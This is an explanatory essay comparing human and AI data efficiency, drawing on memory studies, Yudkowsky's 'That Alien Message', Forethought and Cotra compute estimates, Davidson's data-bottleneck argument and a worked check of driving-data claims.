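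People later forget much of what they learn. The two-year-olds in Horst and Samuelson's experiment forgot most new names within five minutes. *Large-scale randomized experiments reveals that machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize more effectively* (2021) reports that people remembered more when an algorithm decided what they reviewed and when. They had the same brains and the same material as everyone else, so ordinary study must fall short of what a human brain can do.

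People also choose their data badly. The boundary problem that Castro and colleagues set is one of the few for which we know exactly how well an ideal learner would do, and adults who picked their own examples did much worse.

The most extreme figure is Zheng and Meister's estimate that the senses collect about 100 million times as much information as people use. They illustrate how slowly people use information with examples of people who have trained for years to take it in quickly. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 12 a second. A memory champion learned the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds, at 18 bits a second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, at 5 bits a second.

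The rate of 10 bits a second is a limit on speed, though, while data efficiency is how much a learner gets from each piece of data. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how fast people's actions can select among possible outcomes. A typist who presses the same key slightly harder adds nothing to the rate, because the text stays the same. If only 10 bits a second get through, a 12-year-old has learned everything they know from about 2 billion bits, which makes human learning look more efficient.

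People may remember a fair share of the information that gets past the brain's initial filtering. Mollica and Piantadosi cite the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated in 1986 that an adult's memory holds around a billion bits. At 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, about 6 billion bits get through by age 30, so a 30-year-old would remember about a sixth of them. Both numbers are too uncertain to trust the exact share, but forgetting doesn't seem to reduce the total by a factor of thousands. Most of the loss happens earlier, when the brain discards sensory input, much of which is repetitive.

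Zheng and Meister argue that little of the discarded information shapes the brain unconsciously. They describe kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw edges within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Their visual cortex partly adapted to this range. Even if it had adapted completely, the kittens would have learned only $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. Matching the new range more precisely would take more bits, but probably not many more.

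By this measure, the kittens were very inefficient. In an ordinary room with edges at every angle, ten random edges would all fall within that range about once in 3 million. An ideal learner would notice that something was odd after a few glances, while a kitten's brain takes days or weeks to adapt. But a kitten would be harmed if its visual cortex rewired every time it sat facing a fence. Slow learning can protect an animal from making lasting changes in response to temporary conditions, so part of the apparent inefficiency may be useful.

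A toddler who hears "book" thousands of times before saying it would gain very little from most of those repetitions, even with perfect memory. Some of the data children receive beyond the minimum needed to learn therefore reflects how much parents repeat themselves rather than how well children learn.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Arguments about how much an ideal learner could do often start from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, one bit per second. After about a month and a half, people have received 4.2 million bits, which form a picture, and they develop two main theories of what it shows. A second picture arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are enough to show which theory fits. The objects in the pictures are in five-dimensional space. The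 third picture shows how their motion changes, and from the fifth onwards the pictures look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

By the third picture, the people in the story have received 12.6 million bits, about as many as Mollica and Piantadosi estimate an adult knows about English, and have used them to work out much of the physics of an unknown universe. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein did not come "within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently. He claims that an ideal Bayesian reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame as a possible explanation, though not necessarily the most likely one.

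He accepts that there is an information limit, but thinks people who mention it wrongly assume it must be close to what they are used to. A supernova's power is also limited, for example, but it is still far too great for any protective suit to withstand.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, argues that the claim that a superintelligence would have general relativity under consideration by the third frame of such a video is wrong or at least misleading. An apple falls almost exactly as Newton's theory predicts. In the fifteenth of a second between the first and third frames of ordinary video, it falls about 2 centimetres, and relativity changes that distance by less than the width of an atom, so the frames give no reason to prefer relativity. A reasoner that considers every computable theory also has relativity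 on its list before it sees any apple, so having it "under consideration" requires hardly any data.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, makes a broader objection. Some answers aren't in the data. If someone tells you that they have three siblings, the first a brother and the second a sister, you can't work out the sex of the third, however intelligent you are. The essay's main argument is that even if three frames contained enough information to discover gravity, getting from the images to the theory would take many steps of reasoning, each of which takes time. A learner can skip steps only if it already has useful knowledge, which must have come from earlier learning, evolution or its designer.

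The essay compares this with finding the shortest route through a list of cities. A map contains everything needed to find the answer, but 20 cities already allow 60 million billion possible routes, and the number grows explosively as cities are added. The example shows the difference between the information limit and the feasible limit, and how easily people can misjudge the feasible limit. In 2006, researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. The essay puts exact answers for a couple of hundred cities out of reach, which is true only for someone who tries every route.

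Yudkowsky and his critic are therefore mostly describing different ceilings. People are nowhere near the information limit, as Yudkowsky says, but the critic is right that nobody could reach it. Neither point shows how far people are from the feasible limit. The essay argues that some minimum number of steps must exist but doesn't estimate it. In the story, people make up for scarce data by thinking for decades, which suggests that a fast enough thinker could need much less data than a person. The story is fiction, though, and its author chose a universe whose physics the characters could work out.

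Einstein's case fits both views. He built general relativity mainly on a few facts, such as that all objects fall at the same rate, and a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit helped confirm it. That is very little data for such a powerful theory. But he worked on it for eight years and needed a kind of geometry that mathematicians had developed decades earlier, and more observations of falling objects would not have helped him finish sooner.

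### How far above people the limits might be

Flapping Airplanes, the startup that wants to make models 1,000 times more data-efficient, calls the brain "the floor, not the ceiling". The brain is a floor in the sense that anything it does must be physically possible. Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers don't share, since a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on 20 watts. These are good reasons to expect something could learn better than a brain, but not to expect any particular margin.

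Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tries to estimate how far human learning is from a ceiling. It first compares the computation needed for human learning and AI training. A brain may perform the equivalent of $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, so 30 years of learning would take about $10^{24}$ operations. Forethought assumes that training the first AI system able to automate all of AI research will take $10^{28}$, or 10,000 times as many. Because both numbers are uncertain, it gives a range of 100 to 1 million for this ratio.

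For the gap above people, it lists ways in which learning could be more efficient than a human lifetime and guesses a factor for each:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Training a smaller network on more data than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 |
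| Combining the best of the differences between people | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Copies that share what they know directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 |

These factors multiply to between about 7,000 and 90 trillion. Forethought considers the top figure extremely high and suspects that some of the factors overlap, so it lowers the upper end to 10 billion. Combining the gaps above and below human efficiency, AI training could become between a million and 10 million billion times more efficient than it was for the first system to automate AI research. Forethought notes that this would far exceed any improvement so far. The largest it cites is a hundredfold gain over three years in training a model to match GPT-2.

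The obvious objection is that the sizes of the factors are arbitrary. Forethought says that its estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and that the sizes of several factors are hard to know. Six of the seven have a lower end of 3, based on little or no measurement. If we replace each 3 with a 2, the lower estimate falls from about 7,000 to 640. If none of those six improvements helped, it would be 10. The list gives good reasons to think human learning could be improved on, but we can't work out by how much by multiplying seven guesses.

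The estimate also measures efficiency in computation, not data, and the change that saves the most computation would make the learner less data-efficient. Forethought argues that the brain has far too little data for its size, with $10^{14}$ synapses but only about a billion seconds of experience, each of which it counts as one piece of data. Putting these numbers into the original Chinchilla formula, we find that a network with about 250 million parameters could reach the same loss with nearly 50,000 times less computation, but would need about 8 billion pieces of data, eight times as many as the person.

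The result is also hard to believe. Developers have trained many models of about that size on far more than 8 billion tokens, and none is nearly as capable as an adult. A token isn't the same as a second of experience. Forethought also allows that the brain might follow a completely different scaling law, in which case the factor of 100,000 would have no basis.

Some of the other improvements would save data without making the learner better. An excellent textbook reduces the number of pages a student needs, even if the student is a slow learner. Copies that share knowledge each need less experience of their own, although someone still has to have the experience. Only the learning algorithm, the brain's physical constraints and the differences between people directly concern how much a learner gets from each example. Forethought's factors for those three multiply to between 27 and 30,000,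 but they are guesses about computation, and Forethought offers no corresponding figures for data.

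## Whether human data efficiency is a useful yardstick

Human data efficiency could be a useful benchmark even though nobody knows how far it is below the maximum possible. Researchers use it to argue that better learning methods must exist, to forecast when AI will match people, and to set a target for new methods. A comparison good enough for one purpose may be too weak for another.

Albert Gu argues in *More learning, less data* that because people need so much less data than models, some combination of algorithm, objective and architecture must be able to learn that efficiently. The inference is sound as long as the combination includes whatever people inherit. It refutes the idea that any capable learner must read trillions of words, but it doesn't show what resources it would take to find or build a more efficient one.

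*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) roughly estimates that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations while growing up, and that evolving that brain took about $10^{41}$, or $10^{17}$ times as many. The estimate for evolution assumes that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time over the $10^{16}$ seconds or so since the first neurons, most of them tiny worms whose nervous systems perform some 10,000 operations a second.

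Engineers probably don't have to repeat all of evolution's computation. Training AlphaStar took about $10^{23}$ operations, which by the same estimate is equivalent to a hundredth of a second of evolution, and AlphaStar can do much more than the jellyfish-like animals that had the first neurons. We therefore can't infer from human learning alone whether a method that is equally data-efficient would be cheap to discover or too expensive for any company.

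### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take, using 2020 methods, to train AI that could raise economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She based her six estimates on biological quantities, which she called anchors. Two of them, the lifetime anchor and the genome anchor, depend on how people come to learn so efficiently.

The lifetime anchor starts from the $10^{24}$ operations a human brain performs while growing up and assumes that AI methods are within a modest factor of a child's learning efficiency. Cotra doubted this, partly because GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, so she raised her central estimate a thousandfold, to $10^{27}$. She raised it again, to $10^{28}$, after discounting amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since someone would presumably have built such a system if it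 were that cheap. She gave this anchor a 5% chance of being right.

For the genome anchor, she used a general formula for the computation $C$ needed for training:

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the number of operations per second of experience, $H$ is the length of one training example in seconds, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of examples, which grows with the number of parameters $P$. Cotra set $P$ at 750 million, one parameter for each byte of the human genome, and $F$ at $10^{16}$, somewhat more than a brain performs. She assumed that a system has to learn how to learn, as our ancestors did over many generations, so each example lasts about five years. Her middle estimate was $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations, which implies about two billion five-year examples.

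She gave the genome anchor a 10% chance. Ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter at each step, but the network this anchor assumes would perform millions, so researchers would need a compact design that nobody knew how to make. She also thought it counted against the anchor that no AI could learn a complex new game in minutes, since by the anchor's estimate, training one with a brain the size of a small animal's should have cost only about $2 million.

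In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander considers Cotra's combined estimate, which centred on the 2050s, about twenty years too late. He mainly blames her estimate of how quickly training methods would improve, which has nothing to do with biology. Cotra expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Together with spending and cheaper chips, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A later version of the model with the newer numbers points to 2030.

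The anchors mattered much less. Alexander found that the forecast barely changes if we drop all of them except one based on a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. The lifetime and genome estimates differ by a factor of 300,000, but growth of 10.7-fold a year closes that gap in about five years.

A rough check counts against the lifetime anchor, but not decisively. Alexander puts GPT-3's training at about $10^{23}$ operations. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth would bring the 2026 equivalent to about $1.5 \times 10^{29}$. That is more than ten times the middle of Cotra's estimate, yet economic growth is nowhere near 30%. However, Cotra allowed for much larger requirements, and new technology takes time to affect the economy. The evidence on the genome anchor has changed too. Models can now learn unfamiliar games from the prompt, as ARC-AGI-3 shows, but the largest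 have over a thousand times as many parameters as the anchor assumes, and they learned mostly from text, not from five-year episodes.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the rapid improvement in efficiency may come from better data, much as Patel and Han found in their small training runs. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that AI has been catching up with people at learning. A forecast measured in computation can be roughly right about dates without being evidence about data efficiency.

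### Davidson's target

Tom Davidson of Forethought treats human data efficiency as a level that AI will reach late. In September 2026 he examined whether a shortage of data would prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress keeps accelerating. He starts from the point when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He expects those systems to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than people, but much worse at learning from little data.

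The systems could still match human researchers because people have written so much about current methods. A model knows about transformers from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, not just the paper that introduced them. If AI invents something equally important, nobody will have written tutorials about it yet. A few papers might be enough for a good human researcher but not for the model, so it would be worse at using its own invention than at using the old method. Davidson calls this a paradigm tax. A company can make up for this disadvantage by having AI write a large and varied set of examples, or by improving how models learn, but both take time and computation.

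He doesn't think data problems would stop progress from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. If two successive advances would have taken four months and one month, a 50% delay would make them take six months and six weeks. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process.

By the end of it, he expects AI to need as few real-world examples as a person, or fewer. He is unsure whether training from scratch will ever be that efficient. He is more hopeful about practice on synthetic data and about much longer in-context learning, in which a model would store what it learns in a richer form than words. If these fail, huge numbers of AI researchers could search for a different approach.

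Human data efficiency is a practical target because employers have to design jobs that people can learn. A system that learns as efficiently as a person should therefore manage with the experience a job already provides. Under Davidson's plan for collecting data, AI could often be less efficient than that. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Someone who masters the job in three years needs about a hundredth of that, so an AI system could be 100 times less data-efficient and still learn it. It would have to be as data-efficient as a person only in roles so specific that there is just one person to learn from.

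### Objections to Davidson's argument

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that data efficiency can't solve the problem because the relevant data don't exist for most tasks. The web contains plenty of writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them. Programming is an exception, since the text of a program is the work itself. Reed compares current training for other jobs to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Some data can't exist in advance, such as how millions of customers will respond to a product they have never seen.

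Reed also doubts that AI systems confined to a data centre could recognise a good learning algorithm without real problems to test it on. He notes that on one programming benchmark, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted.

Davidson answers that learning algorithms transfer to new areas much better than trained networks. The AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers could develop an algorithm on mathematics and code, then test it on online games, accounting software and government computer systems. Success would be good evidence that the algorithm works on other tasks with quick feedback, but weaker evidence that it could learn to run a company, where the results of a decision may take years to appear.

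Reed is right that every learner needs some experience. But people also start new jobs without the relevant experience, and get it by doing the work badly for a while. How long an AI system would have to do the work badly depends on its data efficiency, so Reed's objection is a reason to care about the human benchmark.

Another objection concerns the start of the process. Researchers need taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running. According to *Research is exploration*, this taste comes from experience and loses value as the field moves on. A commenter on Davidson's essay suggested that an intelligence explosion may therefore be difficult or impossible until AI is about as data-efficient as people. Davidson expects people to keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce at first. Without people, he thinks AI systems could get by with constant testing and very long reasoning,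 though this would be expensive. If he is wrong about that, poor data efficiency would be a barrier to an intelligence explosion rather than just an added expense.

Practical problems also cause delays. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says the supply of top specialists is limited and recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current methods. Reed expects problems like these to add several years.

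Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies would have little reason to train skills into models one at a time if a humanlike learner were close. This practice is only weak evidence against Davidson, who expects it to continue until AI can automate research.

### When an inefficient learner does better

Comparing one person with one model can be misleading because millions of people may use the same model. Patel, who thinks the data gap is a serious weakness, accepts this in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, but a model's developer can spread the cost of such training over billions of sessions.

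The larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on 33 trillion tokens. If people used it for 10 billion sessions, that would be 3,300 training tokens per session. Someone who has heard and read 200 million tokens by adulthood, and then works for 80,000 hours, has received 2,500 tokens per hour of work. Measured by tokens per session or hour of work, the two are close, although the model received 165,000 times as much text. This calculation favours the model only for common tasks, because the training data for a skill that someone needs once a year is spread over few sessions.

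Copies of a model can also pool their experience. People can share what they write down or demonstrate, but they can't merge what their brains have learned. If 1,000 copies work for a year and developers train one model on the results, that model learns from 1,000 years of experience. Even if it is 100 times less data-efficient than a person, it could learn as much in that year as a person would in ten, provided the copies worked on sufficiently varied problems. Davidson points out that nobody can have ten years' experience of a brand-new technique, while thousands of copies could practise it at once.

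Poor data efficiency hasn't prevented major discoveries either. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

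Mathematics is an especially favourable case, though. A model can attempt as many proofs as its developer can pay for, and a computer can check which steps are valid, so the supply of useful examples depends mostly on computation.

### Where data efficiency matters most

Elsewhere, examples arrive only as fast as events happen. Suppose a learner needs $D$ examples of something, and $k$ copies each meet $r$ examples a day. The number of days it takes to collect them is:

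$$T = \frac{D}{k r}$$

If a type of payment fraud changes every three months and a bank sees 20 cases a day, an investigator who needs 50 cases would understand the new pattern within three days. A model that needs 10,000 cases would take 500 days, and by then the fraud would have changed five times. If 100 such banks pooled their cases, the same model would need only five days. Data efficiency matters most when examples are rare, few copies of a model can gather them, or the work changes quickly.

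A robotics company has a limited number of robots, and each gathers experience only in real time. Patel observes that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. The arm must therefore be capable of useful work, but it lacks a program that can control it as well as a person can. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. The human operator has decades of practice with their own hands, but a robot also needs to get that background from somewhere, so the comparison identifies a real obstacle.

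When a language has little text, the amount people have written in it limits how much a model can train on. Some children learn to hold a conversation from fewer than ten million words, which BabyLM models can't do. Developers can first train a model on languages with more text, which probably helps a lot with general knowledge, but the model must still learn the words and grammar of the smaller language from the little text available. Gu expects more data-efficient models to be useful in any field that is short of data or money.

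Private data can be just as scarce. Davidson notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. He thinks the companies could offer to train a separate model for each customer, but such a model couldn't learn from other customers' data, so it would have to learn more from each example.

AI companies could also try to buy the data, but he gives an example of how this could fail. Three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If they all sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, but the third company would have something nobody else had and could take $4, leaving the two sellers with at most $1 between them, less than the $2 they started with. Even if all three agreed to sell, at least one would get $3 or less and could do better by holding out. So the data might stay private even though everyone could gain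 from a deal.

### Checking a claim about driving

A claim about the data gap is easier to judge if we know which unit it uses, what level of performance it refers to, which priors it includes and how much computation each learner does per example. Patel writes that a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice plus 16 years of earlier experience is still at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

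We can use hours as the unit for both learners by assuming that the cars average 30 miles an hour and that the teenager has been awake for 80,000 hours:

| Driving data | Hours | Relative to 20 hours of practice | Relative to 80,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 200 million miles | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 83 times |
| Tesla customers, 10 billion miles | 330 million | 17 million times | 4,200 times |

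If we include the teenager's earlier life, the ratio for Waymo's real driving is far below Patel's range. Tesla's is within it only if every mile its customers have driven with the system counts as training data. Adding three billion simulated miles would raise Waymo's ratio to about 1,300, so the claim about Waymo depends on whether simulated miles count as data.

The levels of performance also differ, and Patel doesn't say how much data the software had used when it first drove as well as a new driver.

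He includes the teenager's earlier experience, which many comparisons leave out, but not inherited biases, which we have no way to convert into hours. The cars may have priors too, since Waymo's simulator is based on a general-purpose world model.

A brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would perform $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ during an hour's lesson. Patel gives no corresponding number for the cars. If their training uses much less computation per hour of driving, the companies might close some of the gap by spending more on computation, without any new learning algorithm.
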